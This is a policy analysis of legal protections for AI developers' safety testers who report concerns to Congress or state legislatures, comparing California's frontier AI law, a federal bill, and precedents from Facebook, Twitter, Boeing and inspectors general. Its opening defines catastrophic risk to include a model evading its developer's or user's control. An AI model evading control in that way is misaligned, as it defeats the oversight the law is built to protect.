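The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the frontier AI law itself. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and the harm must come from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human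 oversight. Sayidali and colleagues criticise this high threshold but leave out the second ground. Because the law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, a tester can use that ground to report a breach of a framework without predicting a catastrophe.

Lawful activity by the federal government doesn't count as a catastrophic risk. A tester who objected to the Pentagon's lawful use of a model would therefore struggle to rely on the first ground, even if she expected many deaths.

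A covered employee can take her report to the state attorney general, "a federal authority", someone with authority over her at work, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. The list doesn't include state legislators. The law doesn't define "federal authority", and a court could read it to include congressional committees or to cover only agencies that enforce the law. A cautious lawyer would tell her to go to the attorney general, who may pass her report to the Legislature but doesn't have to.

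Older California law gives her a second route to state legislators. Employers can't punish any employee, whatever their job, for giving information to a public body that is "conducting an investigation, hearing, or inquiry", if the employee reasonably believes the information reveals a violation of law. A legislative committee should count as a public body, but a private chat with one member might not be an inquiry, so a committee that wants to hear from safety staff should formally open an inquiry first.

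The California law gives strong remedies to the people it covers. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Before trial, a judge can order the developer to stop the retaliation, and must consider whether the dismissal will deter her colleagues from speaking up. The developer also can't make a covered employee sign a contract that prevents these reports.

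Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Officers and directors see the reports at least once a quarter, except those accused in them. Luskin (2025) is otherwise critical of the section but praises it for recognising that employees need a secure way to report and reminders of their rights. After a change of control, though, the new directors will read complaints about changes they may have ordered.

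### The federal bill

A bill now before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would protect people who speak to "any Member of Congress or any committee of Congress". Chuck Grassley introduced it with two fellow Republicans and three Democrats. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. It would protect reports of a violation of federal law, or of a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* places the bill in a long line of whistleblower laws for particular industries, including one for nuclear energy in 1978.

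An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department. If it didn't decide within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including for her legal costs. A company couldn't use a contract or an arbitration clause to take these rights away.

Twice the lost salary may still not compensate someone whose wealth is mostly in company shares. The bill lets a court order "any other appropriate remedy", which could include shares, but naming them would be safer. The bill also protects only a "lawful act". If a tester copied files in breach of her contract or the company's security rules, the company would probably argue that she had lost her protection. The bill doesn't list state legislators, so someone who testified in Sacramento would still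 depend on California law.

AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, wants to add provisions to the bill that would ban agreements that discourage reporting, let a court intervene as soon as there is reasonable cause to suspect retaliation, and protect people who go public when the official routes have failed or the danger is imminent. California already has the provision on court intervention.

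The bill has broad support, but Congress has little time left to pass it. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and it was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It will lapse on January 3 unless Congress passes it by then.

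The House is working on a broader AI package that could also affect whistleblowers. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the package would replace state frontier-safety laws with federal rules. The original draft included its own whistleblower protections. If Congress passed the package without those protections, and the courts read it as displacing the whistleblower section of California's law, safety staff could have less protection than they do now.

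### One tester under six laws

Suppose a tester in San Francisco finds that a new model can help criminals of ordinary skill break into hospital computers. She thinks an attack could kill or seriously injure 20 people, and she tells her managers in a memo that the release should wait. They read her objections, comply fully with the company's framework, and release the model. She then gives her memo to a congressional committee.

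California's AI law probably doesn't protect her, because the 20 casualties she feared are below the law's threshold of 50 and the company kept its promises. Even if she had feared 100 casualties, the law might not have protected a report to the attorney general, because criminals would be directing the attack and the law counts a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. These conditions give a nervous witness a reason to describe the deadliest and most autonomous attack she can defend, which is bad for a committee that wants accurate evidence.

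A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), protects people from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't protect a safety employee who discloses a secret to a legislator without suspecting a violation. The statute also wouldn't stop the company from firing the employee.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report shareholder fraud or breaches of securities rules to certain recipients, including Congress. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that the Act may help employees of listed companies with AI products. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company listed in November 2026. The Act would help the tester if her employer had told investors that the model was safe for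 hospitals. OpenAI isn't listed, so its staff generally can't use this law.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, would apply to a colleague working in the EU. It protects reports of conduct that is unlawful or that defeats the purpose of EU rules, so he could argue for protection even if the release was legal. He would be safest reporting to the AI Office or a national authority. The directive treats telling an elected official as public disclosure, which it protects only in certain cases, such as when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

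New York has the best existing law for the tester's purpose, though it wasn't written for AI. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law is being broken. The protection covers reports to Congress, state legislatures, and their members and staff. An employee normally has to tell a supervisor first, which the tester did when she wrote her memo.

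| Law | Does it cover a lawful danger? | Does it protect telling a legislator? | The San Francisco tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AI law | Only a catastrophic one | Congress perhaps; state legislators no | Probably unprotected |
| Federal trade-secret immunity | No | Probably, in confidence | Unprotected |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | No | Yes, Congress | Unprotected unless a listed employer misled investors |
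| EU directive | Only if it defeats the purpose of EU rules | Only under the conditions for going public | Does not apply |
| New York Labor Law | Yes | Yes | Protected only if she worked in New York |
| Federal bill (not enacted) | Yes | Yes, Congress | Would be protected |

A congressional committee could issue a "friendly subpoena" to a safety employee who is willing to testify, which would help her defend against a claim that she had broken her confidentiality agreement. It probably wouldn't keep her from being fired, because no federal statute in force clearly forbids a private company from firing her for this testimony.

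### What Frances Haugen's documents added

Frances Haugen was a product manager on Facebook's civic integrity team, which worked on election misinformation and related harms. Facebook dissolved the team soon after the November 2020 election and said it was spreading the work across the company. OpenAI later said much the same about its own safety teams. Haugen has said she stopped trusting Facebook to spend what was necessary on safety when it dissolved her team. Before she left in 2021, she copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents. She gave them to The Wall Street Journal, the Securities and Exchange Commission and Congress, and testified before a Senate subcommittee on October 5 that year.

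That August, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn had asked Mark Zuckerberg in writing whether Facebook's research had ever found that its products could harm young people's mental health. Facebook avoided the question in its reply. The documents contained an answer, including an internal slide with the finding that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The senators could therefore compare what Facebook's researchers had told its managers with what the company had told Congress, instead of having only a former employee's opinion to weigh against the company's denial.

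Facebook said the slide was misleading because the one in three referred to girls who already had body image issues. It added that on 11 of the 12 problems in the study, more of the girls who struggled with them said Instagram helped than said it hurt. It also pointed out that Haugen had worked there for less than two years, had never attended a decision meeting with its most senior managers, and hadn't worked on the research she was discussing. These are fair limits on her testimony, but they weaken the documents much less, because a reader can check what the slide says and ask Facebook for the rest of the study.

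Haugen also had a legal advantage that many AI safety staff lack. Facebook was a listed company, so her lawyers could present her evidence to the securities regulator as proof that it had misled investors.

### How a committee should handle an insider's account

An honest tester can be wrong. She may have seen the first draft of a recommendation and missed the meeting where her managers fixed the problem. She may also resent the new managers for reasons unrelated to safety. A committee should therefore ask her what she saw herself, who else was present, and how the managers would respond, and then ask the managers the same questions.

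The committee often doesn't need a safety employee to bring documents. If she can tell committee staff that a memo exists, roughly when she sent it, and who received it, the committee can tell the company to preserve its records and can then subpoena the memo. This keeps her out of the dispute over "lawful" acts. The request should cover several weeks and several authors, because naming the exact memo would reveal to the company who had talked.

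This approach also reduces the risk of leaking dangerous details, because she can report that a model found a way into hospital systems and leave out the method.

Confidentiality is harder to guarantee. The public can't use the Freedom of Information Act to get a committee's files, but the committee can vote to publish them, and members have constitutional immunity for what they reveal in a hearing, which the witness doesn't share. Before she says anything sensitive, committee staff should tell her who will learn her name and who can decide to release it, and suggest that she see a lawyer. In 2019 the House set up an office to train its staff to work with whistleblowers. The office also gives advice but doesn't take complaints.

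The tester also has to worry about how politicians will use what she says. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a social media user suggested televised trials of technology executives, Senator Ed Markey replied that someone would have to "plant new forests" for all the subpoenas. A tester with a narrow complaint about one release might reasonably fear that such a hearing would turn it into an attack on the whole company, or on the president. Having one lawyer from each party take her statement together would make it harder for either party to publish only the parts that suit it. More people would also know her name, so she should be able to refuse this arrangement.

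Committee staff also have to understand what a witness tells them, and Congress is badly equipped for this. Senate staff can use three approved chatbots, but the chamber hasn't authorised the more advanced agents that can carry out tasks on a computer, according to NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026). There are good security reasons to keep such agents away from Senate files, but staff could try some of what a witness describes on a separate computer with no Senate data. They should also be careful with the approved tools. One is ChatGPT, and a staffer who used it to summarise a complaint about OpenAI would be putting the complaint into OpenAI's own product.

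## What happens when the legislature is itself partisan?

Most research finds that members of Congress, at least in the House, investigate a president more when he belongs to the other party, although scholars disagree about whether the extra investigations do any good. These findings concern government agencies, so they are only indirect evidence about private companies. For AI developers' safety teams, the main risk may be that Congress examines one company because its owner supports the opposing party and ignores another whose safety team is in worse shape.

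### The research on divided government

Government is divided when one party holds the presidency and the other controls at least one chamber of Congress. In *Divided We Govern* (1991), the political scientist David Mayhew argued that this made little difference to the number of high-profile investigations. David Parker and Matthew Dull disputed that in *Divided We Quarrel* (2009). They measured how often Congress investigated the executive branch from 1947 to 2004, how many days the investigations lasted and how many pages they produced.

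*Bergdahl, Benghazi, and Beyond* (LegBranch, 2014) summarises findings that congressional investigations were more frequent and longer under divided government, but only in the House, and that popular presidents faced fewer investigations. *Divided government matters* (Parker, 2010) reports that investigations jumped again in 2007–08, when a Democratic Congress faced a Republican president.

Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler's book *Investigating the President* (2016) covers a much longer record, nearly 13,000 days of hearings between 1898 and 2014. In an article for Good Authority, they explain that divided government has the strongest effect when the parties are far apart. From the late 1930s to the 1970s, conservative Democrats often sided with Republicans, and Democratic committee chairs sometimes investigated Democratic presidents. J. William Fulbright, for example, challenged Lyndon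 Johnson over Vietnam. In more polarised periods, including the present one, the president's party has mostly ignored calls for serious investigations.

Their explanation is that voters judge members of Congress partly by the president who leads their party, so members have a reason to protect him. In *Sustained congressional investigations into the president can seriously erode their popular support*, Kriner and Schickler (2014) studied 3,500 hearings from 1953 to 2006 and estimated that 20 more days of hearings cut the president's approval by about 2.5%.

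Lowande and Peck (2015), in *Congressional Investigations and the Electoral Connection*, tested whether elections drive partisan investigations. State legislatures chose senators until the Seventeenth Amendment in 1913, while voters had always elected the House. If members investigate to please voters, the amendment should have changed the Senate's behaviour but not the House's. Using investigations from 1791 to 1926, Lowande and Peck found that the amendment substantially increased the Senate's tendency to investigate a president of the other party.

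*How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era* (Reynolds and Maehr, 2023) has the best figures on the size of the effect in recent years. Democrats controlled the House from 2019 to 2022, first with a Republican president and then with a Democratic one. House committees held 405 hearings to oversee the executive branch in the first two years and 323 in the next two, a fall of about 20%. They also sent roughly three times as many oversight letters in the first two years. The pandemic inflated that ratio, because committees that couldn't meet wrote letters instead, but the share of their letters devoted to executive branch oversight also fell, from 63% to 32%. The comparison covers only two Congresses, and an investigation of the January 6 attack on the Capitol took up much of the second.

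Other scholars doubt that partisanship explains most oversight. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) found that committees also hold vigorous hearings under unified government, often directed at agencies that share the committees' views, and interpreted these hearings as attempts to improve policy. Paul Light, who studied the 100 most significant investigations of executive branch failures between 1945 and 2012 for Brookings (2016), concluded that divided government did not hinder good investigations and was not the main cause of bad ones.

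Oversight also varies by committee. Parker and Dull (2013), in *Rooting Out Waste, Fraud, and Abuse*, found more investigations by partisan House committees and fewer by committees that mainly hand out benefits to members' districts. Resources can matter more than party. Reynolds and Maehr cite research in which the extra hearings under divided government disappeared when a committee had few staff.

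A change of party control will probably produce more oversight of the executive branch, but not necessarily better oversight. Parker warned that "more investigation need not imply better government".

### Why companies are a different target

None of these studies measures how Congress treats an AI developer, and Reynolds and Maehr deliberately left out inquiries directed at private companies. A committee chair from the president's party has less reason to avoid a hearing on OpenAI than one on the executive branch, because embarrassing OpenAI does not necessarily embarrass the president.

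Such a chair might even prefer to investigate companies. After Republicans won the presidency and both chambers in 2024, Bloomberg Law's *New Congress Expected to Zoom to Private Sector Investigations* predicted that their chairs would focus on private companies and the outgoing Biden administration. The AI inquiries of 2026 fit the prediction about companies. Josh Hawley investigated OpenAI, and Andy Ogles and a Democrat sought a briefing from it. JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026* describes bipartisan letters to technology companies about the harms of chatbots, with the Republican senator Bill Cassidy among the signers.

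The parties cooperated less when that meant questioning the administration. All five senators who asked about the Commerce Department's June restrictions on Anthropic were Democrats. Nvidia is a partial exception, because Republican-led House committees went ahead with their interview of Jensen Huang even though the president had supported him. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) quotes the Republican senator John Curtis asking who in the government had "weighed in" with Nvidia's board. A suspected link to Chinese espionage may have made it easier for Republicans to break with the president. These are only a few cases, but a committee seems more likely to get bipartisan support for asking whether OpenAI's managers overruled a tester than for asking whether the White House told them to.

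### What changes on January 3

Democrats will control both chambers from January 3, 2027, which will also give them the committee chairs and control of most subpoenas. ABC News' *Democrats take the House. Here's what they plan to investigate* (2026) reported that Robert Garcia, who will chair the House Oversight Committee, posted "Lawyer up" on election night.

That warning was also meant for companies. Semafor's *Democrats plan to investigate Trump through corporate America* reported before the election that the party's progressives and centrists agreed on pursuing businesses that had courted the administration. One reason is that if the White House refuses to hand over documents, investigators may turn to companies, which risk more by refusing, as National Law Review's *Preparing for Congressional Oversight in the 120th Congress* points out. James Comer, the Republican who has chaired the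 Oversight Committee, told Semafor he saw "a lot of smoke and mirrors" in the Democrats' accusations.

Investigating companies in this way could help uncover government pressure on safety staff, because a developer may have the only copy of a message in which an official asked for a change to a model. It is a poor way to find companies whose managers weakened their safety teams without government involvement.

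Democrats' announced plans so far suggest they may neglect that second problem. Hendrix and Jackson keep a running list of the technology investigations that lawmakers have promised. All four entries for November 23 are about Nvidia and Huang's return, including incoming Speaker Hakeem Jeffries's promise to investigate the company and the Commerce Department. Export controls are a serious subject, but investigating them would not involve anyone who tests AI models.

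National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* expects hearings and document requests on safety incidents and model testing early in 2027. Maria Cantwell, the likely chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, wants independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that Democrats are preparing many bills on AI and data centres. But the president can veto them, and most need 60 votes in the Senate, where ABC News put Democrats at 53 seats on election night. So for the next two years, Congress may learn more from its investigations than from new reporting laws.

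The change of party control could also affect how hard members press each developer. Some Democrats may see Anthropic mainly as a company that resisted the Pentagon, and ask it fewer questions about why it dropped its pledge to pause. They would probably be tougher on Elon Musk's company. Neither attitude would depend on how well the company's safety staff did their jobs.

### Twitter after Musk

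Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter is a close precedent for a change of control at an AI developer, because the staff who protected users left, a regulator asked what had happened, and a congressional committee then investigated the regulator.

In May 2022, before the sale, Twitter settled with the FTC. According to AppleInsider, the commission alleged that the company had asked users for personal information to secure their accounts and then used it to target advertising. Twitter paid $150 million and accepted a stricter version of a 2011 order, which required a privacy and security programme and regular outside assessments.

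Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on October 27. A week later, the company began laying off half its workforce. Fortune (2022) reported that the company had cut a six-person information security team and dismissed at least a dozen other people who worked on security, privacy and compliance. On November 10, Lea Kissner, the chief information security officer, resigned along with the chief privacy officer and the chief compliance officer. They left the day before Twitter's compliance report to the FTC was due, according to The Record's *FTC tracking developments at Twitter with 'deep concern' after CISO resigns*. The Press Herald reported that Yoel Roth, the head of moderation and safety, left at the same time, a day after he appeared with Musk to reassure advertisers.

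The FTC responded publicly that day, saying it was watching "with deep concern" and was ready to enforce the order. Alex Spiro, Musk's lawyer, told employees that Twitter had spoken to the commission and that the legal department was handling its obligations. Within a month, the FTC was asking whether Twitter still had the resources to comply, according to a New York Times report quoted in a letter on the Senate Commerce Committee's website. That was the right question after such a change of control, and the FTC could ask it only because the order was already in force.

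The FTC went on to make more than 350 demands in 12 letters, according to the Washington Times (2023). It wanted details of the layoffs, because it feared they had left users' data unprotected. It also wanted internal communications relating to Musk, the reasons for firing one of the company's lawyers, and the names of journalists to whom Musk had given access to company records. On March 7, 2023, the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee and its new subcommittee on the "weaponization" of government published a 113-page staff report on the FTC's requests.

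Republicans called this harassment. Jim Jordan, who chaired the House committee, and Senator Ted Cruz wrote to Lina Khan, the FTC's chair, that Democrats had unduly influenced the commission, pointing to seven Democratic senators who had urged it to investigate Twitter, according to Communications Daily's *Jordan, Cruz Claim FTC Harassed Twitter After Musk Deal* (2023). But the FTC had stated its concern a week before those senators wrote. In October 2024 the House Judiciary Committee (2024) publicised a second report, which claimed that Khan had called for an immediate vote on the 2022 order days after Twitter announced the sale to Musk. Khan denied that Musk was the reason. The committee acknowledged in its own account that the FTC had been considering action for years. In 2020 Twitter had told investors to expect a penalty of $150 million to $250 million.

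In July 2023, Musk's company, by then called X, asked a federal judge to end or change the order and to stop the FTC from questioning Musk under oath. X also alleged that FTC staff had pressed Ernst & Young, the company's outside assessor, to reach a negative finding, which the government disputed. The judge refused both requests that November.

Khan gave the FTC's side in a February 2024 letter to Jordan, writing that Musk had told staff to give the journalists full access to Twitter's systems, which would have broken the order, and that experienced security employees had arranged safer, limited access instead. If her account is right, the FTC had good reason to ask about the journalists, and the remaining security staff had protected users and the company by not doing what its owner asked. The FTC learned this by questioning former employees under oath.

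The FTC was justified in asking Twitter about layoffs, budgets and who could access users' data. Its demand for communications about Musk was so broad that it was harder to defend, and asking a company for reporters' names will always look threatening to the press. Jordan's committee could legitimately question both requests. But it also treated the staffing questions as part of the alleged harassment, and a regulator who remembers this might hesitate to ask an AI developer why its head of safety has left.

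### When scrutiny becomes pressure

Jordan's committee also investigated people outside government who studied harmful content. The Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that researched online abuse, had helped track false claims about the 2020 election and, in doing so, reported some posts to social media platforms. Republicans on the committee argued that this helped the government suppress lawful speech, while the researchers said the platforms made their own decisions. In April 2023 the committee subpoenaed Stanford for the group's communications.

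The director left that November, and in June 2024 Platformer reported that Stanford was winding the group down after spending millions of dollars on legal costs. Stanford denied that it had dismantled the observatory because of outside pressure, and said that the group's founding grants were running out and its child safety work would continue. Private lawsuits had added to the costs, so the committee was not the only cause. Still, the committee's members got much of what they wanted without passing legislation or proving any wrongdoing under existing law, and Jordan celebrated the news as a win for free speech.

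Jordan had already started to apply the same argument to AI. A December 2024 staff report accused the Biden administration of trying to control AI in order to suppress speech. In March 2025 Jordan asked 16 technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, to voluntarily provide their communications with that administration about restricting what AI models could produce. Musk's xAI was not among the 16. Two weeks earlier Jordan had subpoenaed eight technology companies, including three of the five named here, but those subpoenas were about censorship by foreign governments.

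Jordan had a fair subject for an inquiry, since Congress should know when officials informally pressure a company over what its chatbot may say. Democrats asked a similar question about the Trump administration in August 2026. But the same records also contain the judgements of people who decide, for example, whether a model should refuse to write racist abuse or to give instructions for a weapon. A tester who expects a hostile committee to read her notes may leave out problems with racist abuse. Under a Democratic committee, another tester might exaggerate a danger to avoid blame for missing it.

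The difference between scrutiny and pressure depends mostly on what a committee asks for and threatens. A committee can reasonably ask when the testers reported a result, who read it, whether managers changed it, and how many people worked on it. The answers are the same whichever party asks. If the chair instead tells the company that its threshold for dangerous content is too strict, and hints at a subpoena unless the company changes it, the chair is trying to do the testers' job. The risk of pressure is greater still if the chair publishes the testers' names.

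A safety employee can't know a chair's motives, so a more useful test is whether the chair's questions would apply equally to a company he likes. Republicans who formed the select committee on the 2012 attack in Benghazi said they wanted the truth, while Democrats said the Republicans wanted to damage Hillary Clinton. Lowande and Peck note that an investigation can serve a member's ambitions and still inform the public. Harry Truman built his reputation on an investigation that people regarded as fair.

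### Money from the people under investigation

Campaign spending may also give legislators reasons to be gentle or harsh. Musk spent at least $474 million supporting Republicans in the 2026 elections, according to a CNBC figure cited by Barrientos in *Big Tech CEOs Could Soon Be Forced to Testify Under Oath*. Republicans who benefited from that money have a reason not to ask what happened to the safety team at Musk's xAI, and Democrats who won despite it have a reason to investigate all his companies. If Democrats subpoena xAI in 2027, Musk can call it revenge, but reports of departing safety staff could still justify the subpoena.

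Other people in the industry have paid for campaigns more directly about AI law. Leading the Future, a political committee that favours lighter regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Other legislators now know that writing a safety law can bring a well-funded opponent, whatever effect the campaign had on his race.

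Anthropic has spent money on the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Brad Carson, who has argued for whistleblower protection, helped set up the Public First campaign. Anthropic's money may help elect legislators who want stricter laws, but it also helps a developer choose the people who will oversee it. A legislator who owes a seat partly to that money may find it awkward to ask why Anthropic weakened its safety policy.

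None of this proves that a donor bought a decision, and the spending is generally legal. When members open an inquiry, they could at least disclose what they and the groups supporting them have received from the developer, its senior managers and its competitors. Competitors belong on that list because an investigation of one developer can help another.

### Which remedies might help

A request signed by both parties is harder for a company to dismiss as an attack and more likely to survive an election. But in 2026, the bipartisan request to OpenAI from Ogles and Ramirez was one of the vaguest. The sharper questions about the safety function came from Casar's Democrats and from Blumenthal alone. Members may have to leave out their best questions to get a signature from the other side. Bipartisan agreement also doesn't guarantee fairness, because both parties can dislike the same company.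 A bipartisan signature probably matters more on a subpoena than on a letter, because the company has to comply and the second signer can insist on narrowing the demand.

Shared access to the records guards against a chair who quotes the one alarming sentence in a memo and leaves out the paragraph that explains it. House rules treat a committee's records as the property of the House and generally let every member see them, but the minority can't ask to read a document unless it knows the document has arrived. House committees often tell companies to deliver one set to each party's staff, and a committee that requests safety records should always do so. This makes leaks more likely, so the most dangerous technical details should stay in a secure reading room that both parties can use.

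Nonpartisan technical staff could help most by wording the questions and interpreting the replies. GAO already employs some, and its chatbot tests produced findings that members of either party could use. Congress once had a separate Office of Technology Assessment, which opened in the early 1970s. Its board had six Democrats and six Republicans, but the office depended on the majority for money and closed in 1995 after a new Republican majority stopped its funding.

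Nonpartisan staff also can't make a chair investigate a friend. *No Matter Who Wins Telecom Media and Technology Companies Should Prepare Now*, by the law firm Wiley, predicts more scrutiny of technology companies whichever party is in charge, but some companies could still face much more of it than others. The best way to limit favouritism is to ask every frontier developer the same questions at the same time each year, which could cover staff, computing power and overruled advice. This is routine oversight and would need only a few committee staff. If Congress had started before Musk became one of the Republicans' largest donors, it would also have a record of xAI's safety team from that time, which Democrats could compare with what the company tells them in 2027.

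## Which protections have held when control of an overseen office changed?

In recent American cases, officials have mostly kept their posts when someone else had to consent to their removal, and lost them when the law required only advance notice. The cases are few, and nearly all involve government employees. Two offices outside AI most resemble a developer's safety staff. Boeing paid employees who certified aircraft on the government's behalf. Inspectors general answer to the head of the federal agency they investigate but also report to Congress.

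Only the inspectors general went through a change of control, when a new president dismissed most of those at the major agencies in his first week. Boeing's employees had the same employer throughout, so their case is mainly about pressure from managers.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' staff do much of the work of certifying a new plane. At Boeing, these employees (formerly called authorized representatives, now unit members) were supposed to represent the FAA's interests, but Boeing paid them and set their workloads. An AI tester who checks a model against a published safety framework has a similar conflict of interest but no formal duty to a regulator.

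Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed all 346 people aboard. Both involved flight-control software that relied on a single sensor. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports on an 18-month investigation by the committee's Democratic majority. The committee held five hearings, sent 23 letters and conducted two dozen official interviews. It received about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. Congress is not known to have obtained anything comparable from an AI developer.

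The records showed that in June 2016, more than two years before the first crash, Boeing engineers had predicted some of the problems behind it and asked whether pilots would struggle if the software activated repeatedly. Their colleagues dismissed these concerns or dealt with them inadequately, which is the aviation equivalent of overruling a safety recommendation.

A whistleblower also gave the committee an internal survey from November 2016, when Boeing was certifying the plane. More than 520 people in the delegation programme took part. Of the authorized representatives who responded, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, and four-fifths of those said it had happened more than once. Their comments mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of having two roles. When committee members asked about the 39%, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, replied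 that 97% understood how to report undue pressure. Both figures can be true, so a committee that asks an AI developer only whether its testers know how to report pressure will not learn how many have experienced it.

The survey measured employees' perceptions, not whether any of them had approved something unsafe. After the second crash, the FAA opened investigations in June 2019 and March 2020 into possible violations in the programme. In a letter that July, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) cited a Bloomberg report linking these investigations to undue pressure.

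Warnings that stayed inside the company achieved little. In mid-2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the planes, told the head of the 737 programme that tired staff and schedule pressure were endangering safety, and recommended stopping the production line. After he retired and the first plane crashed, he wrote to Muilenburg, to Boeing's lawyers and, on February 19, 2019, to every board member. The letter to the board was sent less than three weeks before the second crash, and he says no director ever replied.

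The committee found no evidence that the production problems Pierson described contributed to either crash, so stopping production might not have saved anyone. But his experience is a reason to doubt a reporting line that ends at the board. One of the directors he wrote to, David Calhoun, later replaced Muilenburg as chief executive. The FAA took five months to arrange an interview with Pierson, and the committee's staff concluded that the agency acted only under public pressure from Congress.

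### What changed at Boeing after 2020

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each person a manufacturer selects as a unit member. Supervisors who interfere with a unit member's work can face civil penalties, and the manufacturer cannot forbid unit members to talk to the FAA. The Act also required the FAA to write a safety management standard for manufacturers. The agency was still finishing it in 2024, according to a statement on the Senate Commerce Committee's website.

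The Act also ordered a review by outside experts, who had to report to congressional committees as well as the FAA. They published their findings in February 2024. Koenig (2024) reported that employees who checked Boeing's planes doubted they could raise problems without retaliation, and that constant changes to procedures had confused the staff. Patient Safety Learning (2024) notes that these employees included unit members, whom the Act was meant to protect.

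The panel gave Boeing some credit for reorganising the unit in a way that left fewer opportunities for interference. But managers could still punish members of the unit through pay decisions and through the furlough rankings that determine who loses work first. The FAA published the panel's report, which contains 53 recommendations, and by September had agreed with all of them, including 44 for Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

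A year later, the FAA proposed about $3.1 million in fines against Boeing. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee from outside the unit had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had decided that the plane did not meet the standards. The independence rules gave the FAA specific grounds for a penalty, but they had not prevented the alleged pressure, and the proposed fines were tiny for a company of Boeing's size.

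It is hard to tell whether Boeing's employees faced less pressure after 2020, because the panel's interviews and the 2016 survey measured different things. An AI law could avoid this problem cheaply by requiring the same short, anonymous survey of safety staff every year. A committee could then compare the answers from before and after a takeover.

### Inspectors general and the duty to notify Congress

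Under the Inspector General Act of 1978, inspectors general can read nearly all of their agency's records and subpoena documents from outsiders, including companies. Agency heads generally cannot stop an inspector general's audits, except in some national-security cases. Inspectors general report to Congress twice a year through the agency head, who can add comments but cannot rewrite the report. If an inspector general warns of an especially serious problem, the agency head must forward the warning to Congress within seven days. No AI developer's head of safety is known to have a similar legal right to read managers' files or to send legislators an unedited report.

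The president can dismiss inspectors general but must first give Congress 30 days' notice and a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons". Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides* (2025) reports that Trump did neither when he dismissed 17 of them on January 24, 2025. Each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and only two cabinet agencies kept their inspectors general, according to AccessWDUN (2025). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* records that the agencies then cut off the dismissed officials' access to devices, networks and buildings. This meant that any of them who were halfway through an investigation could no longer reach the evidence.

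Eight of them sued. The government's lawyers argued that limits on removal conflict with the president's constitutional powers. Eric Soskin, a former inspector general of the Transportation Department, supported the government in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* (2025). He argued that the Constitution lets the president dismiss officials at will by default and that the narrow exceptions did not apply. A group of senators filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs.

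On September 24, 2025, Judge Ana Reyes wrote that it was "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate the eight inspectors general he had fired. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) reports that she held that losing 30 days of work was not irreparable harm, which is required for such an order. If she had reinstated them, Trump could have given proper notice and removed them a month later.

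Reyes postponed deciding on back pay until the Supreme Court had ruled on whether Trump could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission. In mid-2026 the Court struck down the commissioners' protection from removal, according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test*. The inspectors general's case then resumed, and on July 20 Reyes told both sides to prepare for motions that could settle it without a trial. No later ruling appears to be public. Reyes has said that the president broke the law, but nearly two years after the dismissals the eight inspectors general have not been reinstated or received back pay.

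Reyes had to weigh the harm to the officials who sued, but Congress also lost a month in which it could have asked what each of them was investigating.

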